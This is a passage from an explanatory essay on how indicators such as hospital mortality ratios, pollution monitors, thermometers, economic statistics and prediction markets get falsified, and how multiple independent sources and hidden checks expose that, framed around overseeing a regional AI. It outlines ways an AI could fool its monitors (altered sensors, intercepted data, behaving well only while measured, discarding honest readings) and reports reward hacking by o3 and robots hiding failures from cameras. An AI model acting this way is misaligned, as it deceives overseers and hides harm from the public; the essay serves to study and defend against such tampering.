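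Suppose a hospital has 550 deaths where the model predicts 500, which gives a ratio of 110. The hospital then adds the palliative code to 100 patients, and the model raises the predicted risk for each of them from 15% to 60%. Expected deaths rise by 100 × 0.45 = 45, to 545, and the ratio falls to 101, although the same 550 people died. The new ratio is fairer than the old one if the 100 patients really were dying when they arrived, but it hides a problem if they were not, and nobody can tell which from the ratio alone.

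In *Hospital standardised mortality ratios and their use as a measure of quality*, Robinson (2010) counted under 400 hospital deaths with the code in April 2004 and more than 1,800 in June 2009. By then five hospitals were applying it to over 30% of their deaths. Hospitals were also recording more illnesses per patient, and the average number of diagnosis codes rose from about three to four. Over five years, a similar ratio calculated by Robinson's company fell by about half, while annual deaths in English hospitals barely changed, from 225,439 to 222,738.

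Robinson worked for CHKS, a commercial rival of Dr Foster, the company that published the HSMR. He thought it unrealistic that patients had become so much sicker. Professor Brian Jarman, who developed the HSMR, thought hospitals were sending milder cases home the same day or leaving them to community services, so the patients who remained were more seriously ill. Both could be partly right. Payment rules also encouraged fuller coding, so hospitals had a reason to record more illnesses even if they ignored the mortality ratio.

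In April 2007 Dr Foster published a hospital standardised mortality ratio (HSMR) of 127 for Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust in the English Midlands. The trust put much of its effort into checking whether poor record-keeping explained the figure. The regulator, relying largely on the trust's own assessment, rated it "good" for 2007–08. A campaign by local people and further reports of high mortality led to an investigation in 2008. It found poor care and unnecessary deaths, which confirmed the warning from the mortality figures and contradicted the trust's self-assessment.

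By November 2009 the positions had reversed. *Patient coding and the ratings game* (Hawkes, 2010) reports that Dr Foster's annual guide ranked Mid Staffordshire the ninth safest trust in England the same year the regulator called it "appalling". Its mortality ratio for broken hips was 19.87, so patients there were supposedly dying at a fifth of the national rate. In *The coding maze*, published by Straight Statistics, Hawkes recounts that when he asked about this, the trust credited "substantially improved coding procedures". He also reports that another trust, Basildon and Thurrock, responded to the worst ratio in the country by recruiting more coders rather than more doctors.

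Bottle and colleagues found that Mid Staffordshire's ratio had fallen in two stages. From 2006 to early 2008 the crude death rate rose slightly, but expected deaths rose faster, at least partly because the trust recorded more illnesses per patient. Observed deaths then dropped sharply from the second quarter of 2008, when the investigators demanded immediate changes to emergency care. The researchers thought the drop was too large and too fast for better care to explain all of it. The trust may have changed whom it admitted, or sent people home sooner to die, which would have lowered the HSMR because it counted only deaths in hospital.

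The three researchers did not accept that coding made the ratio useless. In *Some background to this article* (2011), a response to their own article, they wrote that coding's effect in any one year is "more modest than critics suspect despite occasional exceptions". They said that for a screening tool, it doesn't matter whether a trust scores 118 or 122. Jarman had earlier told Hawkes that palliative coding made little difference to the relative position of the vast majority of trusts, and that analysts can detect sudden changes in coding. A later analysis, Jarman, Aylin and Bottle's *Hospital standardized mortality ratios*, was slightly less reassuring, because it found that a significant minority of hospitals could cross the limits that mark out unusual ones even when the ratio moved only modestly. The researchers also had a commercial interest, since Dr Foster was their unit's main funder.

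Their defence works better for hospitals in general than for one determined to cheat. If most trusts code honestly, coding will have little effect on the average trust's ratio. But an optimiser looking for the easiest way to lower its ratio would try to be one of the "occasional exceptions", and Mid Staffordshire's figure for hips shows how much a single figure can change. AI software that suggests diagnosis codes to doctors would make this even easier. If many hospitals bought the same software, their ratios could all drift together, with no sudden change at any one hospital.

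In response, the national health service introduced a new official measure, the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI), in October 2011. A national steering group had proposed it in 2010, in its report on the national review of the HSMR. The SHMI does not adjust for palliative care, so adding the palliative care code no longer helps a hospital. It also counts deaths up to 30 days after discharge, so a hospital gains less by sending dying patients home. Both changes limit gaming, although the group said it dropped the adjustment because hospitals used the code too unevenly. The group meant the omission to be temporary, but NHS Digital's *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators* (2026) describes the same policy and gives the same reason.

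Without the adjustment, a hospital with many dying patients looks worse than it should. In 2022 Telstra, which had taken over the HSMR, recommended keeping the adjustment for this reason and because the model predicted deaths less well without it. Telstra later dropped the adjustment too, after an outside reviewer advised that this would be fairer, according to an article that Telstra Health UK wrote and sponsored. The SHMI still adjusts for patients' other illnesses, so hospitals can raise their expected deaths by recording more of these illnesses.

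In the latest figures, for 2025, nine of 118 trusts had more deaths than expected. NHS Digital's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) calls a high value a "smoke alarm" that requires investigation, not a measure of the quality of care. It also warns that 16 trusts had a high percentage of invalid diagnosis codes.

### Small groups in a large total

Even a perfectly accurate total can conceal a disaster for a few people. Suppose a region expects *D* deaths a year, and a share *s* of them would normally occur in one group. If something multiplies that group's death rate by *r* and leaves everyone else's unchanged, the new total is

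(1 − *s*)*D* + *rsD* = *D* × [1 + *s*(*r* − 1)].

If the villages that lost their clinics normally account for 2% of a region's deaths and their death rate doubles, the region's total rises by only 2%. In a region with 1,000 expected deaths, that means 20 more.

The total also varies by chance. If deaths are independent of one another, the typical variation is about the square root of the expected number.

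| Expected deaths in the region | Extra deaths when the rate doubles in a group with 2% of them | Typical chance variation in the total | Effect of a 2% error in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 32 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 316 | 2,000 |

In a small region, chance variation hides the extra deaths. In a large region they exceed chance variation, but a 2% error in the baseline could still account for them, and more data does not remove that kind of error. The extra deaths also won't change the total if the AI reduces deaths among everyone else by just over 2%.

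Figures for the villages alone would make the harm much clearer, showing 40 deaths where 20 were expected, with chance variation of typically only four or five. But someone has to publish those figures, and whoever draws the boundaries can split the villages among several larger districts. Outsiders could avoid this problem if they had access to records for small areas and could group them as they liked, subject to privacy rules.

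When many small groups are checked, some will look alarming by chance. If an ordinary group has a 0.2% chance of falling outside the limits, a search through 1,000 groups should produce about two false alarms. Real data can produce many more alarms. Bottle and colleagues report that 59 of 149 English trusts fell outside such limits in 2008–09, and the chart could not show how many of them differed in quality of care rather than in coding or types of patient. An AI could use past false alarms to dismiss a real cluster of deaths.

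### Harms that never appear as deaths

Most of what people fear from a badly run society doesn't kill them, or not for a long time. Blindness, poverty, imprisonment, humiliation and the pain of patients whose clinic has closed can all get worse while the death rate falls. Some restrictions even reduce deaths. An AI rewarded only for keeping people alive could stop them from travelling and be rewarded for the fall in road deaths.

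Physical measurements of living people can reveal some of this harm. Brainerd used children's heights, which reflect nutrition and illness during growth. Among 13-year-old boys in Moscow, average height rose from the 15th percentile of American growth charts for those born in 1945 to the 36th for those born in 1956, then fell to the 27th for those born in 1978. Seven-year-old boys who had lived through the whole siege of Leningrad, and so would not appear in a count of its deaths, were about 7 centimetres shorter than boys of that age in 1936.

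Selection can also bias height data. Soviet researchers sometimes left out children who were chronically ill or looked poorly nourished, and said so in their notes. Deaths can distort the average too. Boys born in Moscow in 1943 were taller for their age when measured in 1950 than boys born there in 1941. Brainerd suggests that rationing may have shared food more equally, that the children may have caught up after the war, or that the shorter and weaker ones may have died. In the last case, the deaths would have raised the average height, and only a count of deaths could have revealed this.

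## Physical sensors, and how several sources expose a false one

Measuring children can reveal harm that a count of deaths misses, but someone has to find and measure them. A physical sensor automatically measures conditions such as temperature, pressure or dust in the air, often every few minutes, so it can show that a village's air has become dangerous years before anyone dies of it.

A false temperature reading may cause no trouble for anyone, so it can stay in the record for good unless someone compares it with another source. A false death record is more likely to be caught because it soon causes trouble for a widow, a bank or a pension fund.

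### Four ways to get a false reading

Suppose the regional government also lets its AI run the traffic lights and the district heating plant. It judges the AI by a monitor in the main square that measures PM10, which is airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, small enough to breathe in. The AI could lower the reading honestly by cleaning the plant's exhaust. It could also:

- alter the instrument, for example with a software update that makes it read 20% low;
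- alter the instrument's immediate surroundings, for example by sending a lorry to spray water around the monitor every morning;
- alter the data on the way, by replacing the numbers between the monitor and the public database;
- behave well only while measured, by burning cleaner fuel during the hours when the monitor takes its samples.

In the last case every reading is correct, but it still counts as tampering because residents want to know how dirty the air usually is, and it is usually as dirty as before. Seals and inspections protect an instrument, a fence protects its surroundings, and encryption protects the data in transit, but none of them stops a plant from burning clean fuel only when measurements are scheduled.

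### A thermometer in Paris

In April 2026 somebody appears to have interfered with a thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris, probably by heating the air around it. Météo-France, the national weather service, runs the station, and pilots and air traffic controllers rely on it. Mealha (2026), in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?*, reports that the betting website Polymarket used this sensor alone to settle bets on Paris temperatures.

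Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the recorded temperature jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April, each time setting the day's maximum. On 15 April, the temperature had peaked at 18.8°C in the afternoon and was falling when the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Humidity plunged at about the same time. Gamblers had bet roughly $1.4 million on the two days combined, and each day's total was more than double the usual amount. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) describes one gambler who made a profit of $21,398 on a $119 bet.

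Météo-France examined the data, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police. It told DL News that the complaint rested partly on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments", which are stronger evidence than unusual readings alone.

There are only suspicions about who did it, how, and whether the winning gamblers were involved. The popular theory of a battery-powered hairdryer began as a guess on internet forums, and nobody had confirmed a cause when *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) covered the case. The fall in humidity fits the theory, since heating air without adding water lowers its relative humidity, but it fits the use of a lighter equally well.

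A reading of 22°C was plausible for April. The station's climate record, data.gouv.fr's *Fiche climatologique* (2026), gives an average April maximum of 15.8°C and an April record of 28.6°C, so software that only rejects impossible values would have accepted both spikes. But the spikes came at an odd time of day and rose unusually fast, and no other weather station in the area recorded anything similar. Money depended on the station's readings, which gave people a reason to check them as well as to falsify them. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather insurance for clients at the airport, watches the station closely for that reason and noticed both spikes. Volunteers at Infoclimat, a French weather association, noticed them too.

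The case illustrates the two costs. To win such a bet without tampering, a gambler would have to warm the air over an airport, so *F* is more than anyone could pay. *T* may have been the price of a hairdryer plus some risk of arrest. Even when nobody can change a physical quantity, its indicator can be easy to falsify if it depends on one poorly guarded instrument. Polymarket responded by settling later bets with a sensor at another airport, Le Bourget, without refunding the earlier ones, so the later bets still depended on a single sensor.

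### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen passed emissions tests for years without tampering with the regulators' instruments. US regulators measured a car's nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog, while the car ran on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. The US Environmental Protection Agency reported in a September 2015 notice of violation that software in the diesel cars monitored the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. When these matched a test, the software ran the emissions controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

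In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University found the gap by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, from a different maker, mostly stayed within the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and admitted to the software only when regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models.

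The laboratory readings were accurate, so a better laboratory would not have caught Volkswagen. The company could cheat because the test looked so different from ordinary driving. Cheating was also cheap, because engineers had to write the software only once for about 11 million cars worldwide, whereas cleaner exhaust would have added to the cost of every car. AI developers likewise test one system and then run many copies of it. If the system can tell a test from ordinary use, good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Testers can guard against this by measuring during ordinary use, as the university did, or by repeating measurements without warning, as some auditors do.

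### When China automated its air monitors

Chinese cities provide unusually good evidence of how much people can distort a physical measurement when they handle the data. The central government suspected local officials of tampering with pollution figures, and it automated PM10 monitoring as part of its "war on pollution". *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) used the changeover to estimate how inaccurate the old figures were.

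They used regression discontinuity rather than comparing one year with the next, because weather, traffic and industry also change between years. The method suits cases where a rule or procedure changes on a known day. The researcher fits one trend to the data before that day and another to the data after it, then measures the gap between the two on the day itself. A city's air doesn't usually become much dirtier overnight, so if reported PM10 is around 100 micrograms per cubic metre up to a Tuesday and around 135 from the Wednesday, when the monitors became automatic, the new way of measuring is the likely reason.

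Greenstone and colleagues ran 654 of these comparisons across cities that automated on different days, so a storm or factory closure that coincided with the changeover in one place could not easily explain the overall result. Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately after automation and stayed up. If the automatic readings were right, the old ones had left out about a quarter of the pollution (35 ÷ 135 ≈ 26%).

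New equipment might read higher than old equipment even when everyone is honest, so tampering may not explain the whole 35%. In an earlier version of the study (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020), under-reporting was greater in poorer cities and in cities with higher actual pollution. A purely technical difference could grow with pollution, but it is harder to see why it would depend on income. The pattern also means that pollution warnings were least accurate where people most needed them.

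After automation, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, and such searches strongly predict purchases. Residents had been breathing the air all along, so if they had judged it well for themselves, a new official figure should have barely changed what they wanted to buy. The rise in searches therefore suggests that the old figures had misled them, although publicity about the new monitors may account for some of it. This bears on the worry about people's approval, because a false number seems to have reduced demand for protection against a harm that people could sometimes see and smell.

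Automation removed local staff from one step in collecting the data but left other steps open to tampering. In 2017 a court in Xi'an sentenced local environmental officials who had blocked the intakes of automatic monitors with cotton. The readings reached the central government unaltered, but they were already wrong when the monitors recorded them. As with the coding of death certificates, whoever runs the national system could now distort every city's figures at once.

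### Five thermometers

A single thermometer's reading cannot show whether it is wrong. Suppose instead that five thermometers are close together, the true temperature is 18°C, and someone makes one or more of them read 30°C.

| False readings | The five readings, °C | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8, 17.9, 18.0, 18.1, 18.2 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| One | 17.8, 17.9, 18.0, 18.1, 30.0 | 20.4 | 18.0 |
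| Two | 17.8, 17.9, 18.0, 30.0, 30.0 | 22.7 | 18.0 |
| Three | 17.8, 17.9, 30.0, 30.0, 30.0 | 25.1 | 30.0 |

A single false reading distorts the mean, and a more extreme one distorts it more. The median is the middle reading when all five are in order. If two readings are falsely high, they take the top two places, and the middle reading is still genuine. A different pair of false readings could shift the median to 18.2°C, but no pair could push it outside the range of the genuine readings. With three false readings, the attacker can fill the middle place and set the median to any value.

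The two accurate thermometers still differ from the other three, so anyone who looks at all five readings will know that something is wrong. One accurate sensor can be enough to raise an alarm, but it takes an accurate majority to settle which reading is right. After an alarm, somebody has to go and check the temperature with a thermometer they trust. If the public sees only the median, it can't see that the readings differ, which is a good reason to publish them separately.

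Even sensors that nobody has tampered with never agree exactly, so a comparison has to allow some difference between them, and an attacker can keep a false reading within that tolerance. If neighbouring stations often differ by 1°C, a false rise of 0.8°C will go unnoticed. A change that small is no use for most frauds, but it can be enough near a legal limit. If the permitted level of a pollutant is 50 and the true level is 52, a factory needs to hide only about 4% of it to appear compliant.

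### Fewer than half

Few real systems have five copies of the same sensor. A water tank might have one gauge each for its level, its inflow, its outflow and the pressure at the bottom. An engineer can still compare their readings, because the level must rise when more water enters than leaves, and the pressure must rise with the level. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many false sensors this kind of comparison can tolerate.

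They describe a system by its state, a list of numbers that says everything relevant about it at one moment. In the simplest version the state *x* and the sensor readings *y* follow

*x*(*t* + 1) = *A* *x*(*t*)

*y*(*t*) = *C* *x*(*t*) + *e*(*t*).

The matrix *A* describes the physics, *C* describes what each sensor measures, and *e* is the attack. The value of *e* is always zero for an uncorrupted sensor and can be any number for a corrupted one, whether the attacker altered the sensor or the link that carries its data. The aim is to recover the true state without knowing which sensors are corrupted.

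Errors in *q* corrupted sensors can be corrected only if, for every pair of different states, more than 2*q* sensors would at some point give different readings. For example, if a full tank and a half-empty one differ on only four sensors, an attacker who controls two of the four can make them read as they would for a half-empty tank when the tank is really full. The readings then fit both a full tank with two false sensors and a half-empty tank with the other two false, so nobody can tell from the readings which is true.

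With *p* sensors, the number of correctable attacks is therefore always less than *p*/2. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that for almost all systems it is the largest whole number below *p*/2, which is two for five sensors and four for ten. This is the same limit as for the median, but it also applies to sensors that measure different things, and the false readings may be as large as the attacker likes.

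"Almost all" here means that the exceptions would have zero probability if someone picked *A* and *C* at random. People don't build sensor networks at random, so a real network can be an exception. Suppose a region has 1,000 water sensors, but only one responds to the well in a remote village. Correcting even a single attack there would require a poisoned well and a clean one to differ on more than two sensors. They differ on only one, and the other 999 don't help. For a small group, the number of sensors that would register harm to that group matters far more than the size of the network.

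The theorem assumes that the equations are linear and exactly known and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. Finding the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the data can also take an impractical amount of computing, so Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster method that works under stricter conditions. Engineers can come close to meeting these assumptions in a water plant. Nobody has such equations for a region's economy or its health, so comparing sources there can usually show only that two of them conflict. Something like the limit at one half probably still applies, since a coordinated majority of sources can always report false data that is consistent.

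### Replayed data

An attacker can record genuine readings during a normal week and play them back while doing damage. If the recording covers every sensor, the readings will agree with one another and fit the physics of the system, because they were true when recorded. In *TRUST Security Seminar*, Sinopoli compares this to intruders looping old security video. The Stuxnet virus, discovered in 2010, hid its sabotage of Iranian uranium centrifuges from the operators in a similar way.

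In *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (2009), Mo and Sinopoli proposed that the operator disturb the system slightly at random and look for the effect in the data. Suppose each extra kilowatt of heating warms a building by 0.5°C over the next hour. The controller adds or removes one kilowatt each hour according to a secret series of coin tosses, such as up, down, down, up. Genuine readings will then tend to be 0.5°C above the usual forecast, then 0.5°C below it, below again and above again, whereas a recording from last month will follow last month's tosses.

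The echo can be fainter than the ordinary noise, so the check is statistical. Each hour the controller predicts the next reading, including the effect of its own disturbance, and subtracts the prediction from the reading it receives. The difference is uncorrelated with the coin tosses if the data are genuine. Replayed data lack the predicted echo, so the difference is then correlated with the tosses, and the correlation becomes clearer with more hours of data.

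A larger disturbance exposes a replay sooner but makes the building less comfortable. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) treats this trade-off as maximising the chance of detection while keeping the loss of performance within a bound. For systems whose equations the operator does not know in advance, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019) proved in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* that their procedure converges on the best disturbance as it learns the equations. Adding a disturbance can be worth the trouble because, as Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues show in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, passive checks that only watch the data can fail against an attacker who knows how the system works and has access to some of its channels.

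The method depends on keeping the tosses secret from the attacker. An AI that runs the heating plant chooses the commands itself, so it would know any disturbance it added, and somebody else would have to add it instead. Inspectors could release a measured puff of harmless dust near the monitor in the main square at random times, then check that it appears in the public data at the right size. They would need to check the size because an AI that cut every true reading by 20% would still show the puff, but 20% smaller.

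### Satellites and official growth figures

Sometimes the most useful comparison is with an instrument that the party under suspicion does not control. Governments compile their own figures for economic growth, and outsiders have few ways to check them. But satellites photograph the whole world at night, and places generally become brighter as they grow richer. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Luis Martínez, 2022) uses this relationship to check reported growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces.

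Martínez found that autocracies report more growth than democracies do for the same increase in night-time light. The results suggest that autocracies exaggerate their yearly growth by as much as 35%, so a government could report growth of up to 5.4% when the true figure was 4%. Martínez tested many other explanations for the gap, including differences in industry, access to the grid and the quality of each country's statistics, and none accounted for it. The gap was also larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced fewer constraints.

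Night lights are a poor measure of any one country in any one year, because a new motorway or a switch to different street lamps can change them. The method shows a tendency across many countries, but it cannot prove that a particular government invented a particular figure. It has worked partly because nobody was trying to manipulate the lights. A government that expected others to judge it by its lights could leave them on all night for much less money than it would take to grow the economy.

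The same approach could work on an AI. Outsiders would need their own instrument to measure something that is hard to change without changing the underlying fact, and enough cases to average out the noise. They would not need to understand the system or have access to its data.

### Why ten sources may be worth fewer than two

The number of sensors matters only if they can fail separately. Sources are independent when their errors have no common cause, so that one fault or one manipulator does not corrupt them all. Five thermometers from the same factory may share a design fault, and a fault or tampering in a single computer can corrupt the readings of every thermometer that reports through it.

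Suppose each of *n* sources has random errors with variance σ², which is the average squared error, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that knowing one source's error tells you nothing about another's, and 1 means that they always err together. The variance of the mean is the sum of all the variances and all the covariances, divided by *n*². There are *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

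variance of the mean = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] ÷ *n*² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

Only the second term shrinks as *n* grows. With ten sources and ρ = 0.5, the result is 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55, so the mean of ten sources still has 55% of the variance of a single source.

| Correlation of errors | 2 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 19% | 10.9% |
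| 0.5 | 75% | 55% | 50.5% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 91% | 90.1% |

*Variance of the mean, as a share of one source's variance*

Averaging two fully independent sources reduces the error variance to 50% of a single source's, slightly lower than averaging a hundred sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. A government with money for more instruments would often do better to buy one from another manufacturer, and have different people run it, than to buy a hundred more of the kind it has.

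The formula describes accidental errors, and deliberate tampering can be worse. Engineers estimate ρ from errors recorded while nobody was attacking. Two brands of thermometer may have had unrelated errors for ten years and still receive their software updates through the same server. Anyone who takes over that server can make both err together, raising the correlation from near zero to near one. Past agreement doesn't reveal such shared weaknesses, so to judge independence, an inspector has to find out who builds, updates, powers and connects the instruments, and who cleans the data afterwards.

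Data cleaning deserves particular suspicion. Networks routinely discard readings that disagree with the rest, which would have removed the Paris spikes. If an AI does the cleaning, it could also discard readings from the only accurate monitor in a town and log that monitor as faulty.

### AI systems and their own measurements

AI developers face these problems directly when they train a system on measurements of its results. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four sets of artificial cases before there were many real ones to study. In the simplest set, short programs describe a vault that holds a diamond, a protector and a robber. Three measurements check the vault: how shiny its contents are, how hard they are, and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In some programs, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally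 hard rock and other lines of code force the other two checks to pass, so all three measurements look good even though the diamond is gone. Another set contains stories about an AI with a profit target that sometimes forges a bank's website to deceive an auditor.

The task was to train a language model to tell real successes from faked ones. For the diamond dataset, the team supplied 5,000 simple programs in which tampering could not happen and 20,000 harder ones, a tenth of which were fakes, without saying which. The team hoped that a model able to predict the measurements would also contain usable information about why they came out well. The team's techniques did better than simple methods on most of the four datasets, but fell short of the best possible score. These results are now old, and the team wrote the tampering into the examples, so none of it came from an AI acting on its own.

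Two years later, AI systems were doing this unprompted. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 was asked to make a program faster. The model found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it as its own, and disabled a step that the timing depended on. METR could see this by reading the code. A robot's failures are harder to trace because its score depends on cameras and other sensors in a room the robot can rearrange.

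*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reviews robots that learn from their own experience and, in some cases, revise how they learn. It distinguishes altering the evidence a judge receives from altering the judge itself. A robot alters the evidence if it moves the camera so that a slipping grasp is out of view, and it alters the judge if it edits the program that decides whether a grasp succeeded. Write-protecting the program prevents the edit but doesn't stop the robot from moving the camera.

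Ordinary error can do similar damage without tampering. In one simulated experiment that Luo and colleagues describe, a learning system kept using a program it had saved for recognising success. The program classified 699 later attempts as successful and was wrong on 91% of them, so the system was learning from failures labelled as successes. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, while two sister runs without the program reached 15.5% and 23.6%. Nothing inside the loop could have revealed the problem, because when the same program both trains and grades a system, its mistakes are counted as progress.

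In one test, AI agents wrote code for simulated robots. Their scores improved on the evaluations they were allowed to consult, then fell by 19 to 41 points out of 100 when the testers changed conditions in ways the agents had not seen. This resembles the gap between Volkswagen's emissions in the laboratory and on the road, but it can happen without cheating, because any system that searches hard for a better score on a fixed test will tend to fit that test.

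Luo and colleagues recommend a "protected success evaluation", a source of judgements that the learning system cannot rewrite. Depending on the hazard, it can combine physical trials that the system never trains on, raw measurements that it cannot overwrite, instruments reserved for the evaluation, and human review. Write-protected raw data let people repeat an analysis if they later doubt the program that did it, much as a doctor's original words let a second coder check a death certificate. Separate instruments help when the raw data are wrong. At least one robotics project already runs its checks as services that its coding agents cannot modify. Much of the rest is advice based on known failure modes, and few teams have tested it over long periods on real machines.

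Luo and colleagues also want developers to state which failures the protected evaluation can detect and which it would miss. Early in training, a robot mostly fails to pick things up, and a sensor that detects whether an object has left the table is good enough. A better robot may lift every object quickly but grip hard enough to crack it. The sensor will correctly record each lift, but the damage will go undetected until someone adds an instrument that measures force.

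## Market prices

A market price can respond to anything a buyer or seller knows, including things that no official thought to measure. A force sensor in a robot's gripper, by contrast, measures only force, and someone has to think of installing it.

### How a price gathers scattered knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that central planners were bound to fail because the knowledge they needed existed only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" in the heads of separate people. He gave the example of a tin mine closing. The people who know about it start to pay or ask more for tin. The price rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less tin, although hardly any of them know what happened.

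A prediction market uses the same process to make forecasts. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 40 cents implies roughly a 40% chance. Suppose a contract pays out if more than 30 people die next year in the villages that lost their clinics. The regional AI's news summaries report that all is well, and the contract trades at 10 cents. A district nurse who knows the patients puts the chance at 40%. If she is right, she gains 30 cents on average for each contract she buys at that price, and her buying pushes the price up, whereas a survey would average her answer with thousands of others.

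Anyone who wants to keep the price at 10 cents has to sell to everybody who thinks that is too cheap. On average this costs

number of contracts sold × (true probability − false price).

With a million contracts, the loss is 1,000,000 × (0.40 − 0.10) = $300,000. The cost of tampering, *T*, therefore grows with the amount that better-informed people are willing to bet.

This protection works only if the contract pays out on the fact itself. If it pays out on an official death count, traders will try to forecast that count, and those who expect officials to falsify it will bet on the false number.

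### Forecasting temperatures and elections

Tomorrow's temperature is a good test of prediction markets because the answer arrives every day and professionals already forecast it. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, used up to five years of prices from Kalshi, a US exchange, for seven American cities. Traders there bet on narrow ranges. If the contracts for 80–81°F, 82–83°F and 84–85°F cost 20, 50 and 30 cents, the market's forecast is

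0.2 × 80.5 + 0.5 × 82.5 + 0.3 × 84.5 = 82.7°F.

Crosier compared forecasts by their root-mean-square error. To calculate it, square each day's error, average the squares and take the square root:

RMSE = √[(*e*₁² + *e*₂² + … + *e*ₙ²) ÷ *n*].

Errors of 1, 1 and 5 degrees give a root-mean-square error of √(27 ÷ 3) = 3, which is higher than their average of 2.3 because squaring gives large errors more weight.

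After the first hour of trading, on the day before the one being forecast, the markets' temperature error was 2.44°F. This was about 10% lower than the 2.70°F error of the best single public forecast, the National Blend of Models. The markets beat that forecast in six of the seven cities, all but Miami, where the weather changes little from day to day and the public forecast was already accurate.

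Traders have an advantage in this comparison because they can read every public forecast before they bet. When Crosier combined six public forecasts, weighting them by past performance, the markets' lead shrank to 3%. Against a simple average of the six, it was 2%. Crosier also left out the 14% of observations with the poorest price quotes, and including them reduces the lead over the National Blend from 10% to 8%. But traders seem to have known some things early, because the National Blend's updates moved towards the market price about four times as far as the market moved towards the updates.

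All these contracts settled on readings from the National Weather Service, a government agency. In mid-August 2026, Kalshi switched some of its temperature markets to The Weather Company, a commercial partner. Gil (2026) reports in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co. on Markets* that the company publishes Kalshi's odds and may earn a fee when its readers open Kalshi accounts. The company has no obvious reason to report a false temperature, but it is less independent of Kalshi than the agency was. As the Paris thermometer case showed, betting on a single instrument also gives gamblers a reason to interfere with it.

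*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that in the 2024 US elections, every market-based forecast of the national presidential race was more accurate than every model based on polls, and that Kalshi also beat the models in the state and Senate races. The many races are weaker evidence than they seem, because polls in different states tend to err in the same direction, so a market that leaned the right way once would look accurate in many places. But on control of the House of Representatives, a trader who believed the FiveThirtyEight model would have made 32 cents per dollar betting against Kalshi.

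Kalshi's markets on individual House districts ran for only six days, attracted little trading and were less accurate. A market on deaths in a few villages would probably have the same problem.

### Attempts to mislead a market

Economists study manipulation in small laboratory markets. Suppose an asset is worth 0, 40 or 100, and the experimenter tells half the traders that it isn't worth 0 and the other half that it isn't worth 100. No trader knows the value, but the two clues together show that it is 40. If the price settles near 40, the market has combined the clues.

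Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter added manipulators to a market of this kind in *Information aggregation and manipulation in an experimental market* (2006). They paid some traders extra for pushing the price up, and those traders made higher offers. The other traders allowed for this by changing the prices at which they would trade, and the market price was as accurate as without manipulators.

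*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which a manipulator trades at bad prices. Informed traders can then make more money, so more people find it worthwhile to become informed. As a result, a manipulator can make prices more accurate on average, as long as other traders are unsure what price the manipulator wants. *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?* reports an experiment in which outsiders estimated an asset's value from its price alone. Some traders tried to mislead them, but there was no sign that the estimates got worse.

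Other laboratory results are less reassuring than those of the 2006 experiment. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) found that well-funded manipulators with a single aim could ruin a market's prices and mislead people who relied on them. Porter had also worked on the 2006 experiment. Even without manipulators, markets pool information less dependably than economists once thought. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) largely failed to reproduce a classic 1988 demonstration of such pooling, but found that markets pooled information well under different rules.

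In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) report the largest test outside the laboratory. They used 817 markets on Manifold, a website where people bet with the site's own currency, which at the time users could convert into donations to charity. In each market, the researchers randomly chose to bet enough to raise the price by 5 percentage points, bet enough to lower it by 5, or do nothing. The bets contained no information, so their effect on the price should have disappeared in an efficient market.

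| Time after the bets | Gap between raised and lowered markets |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

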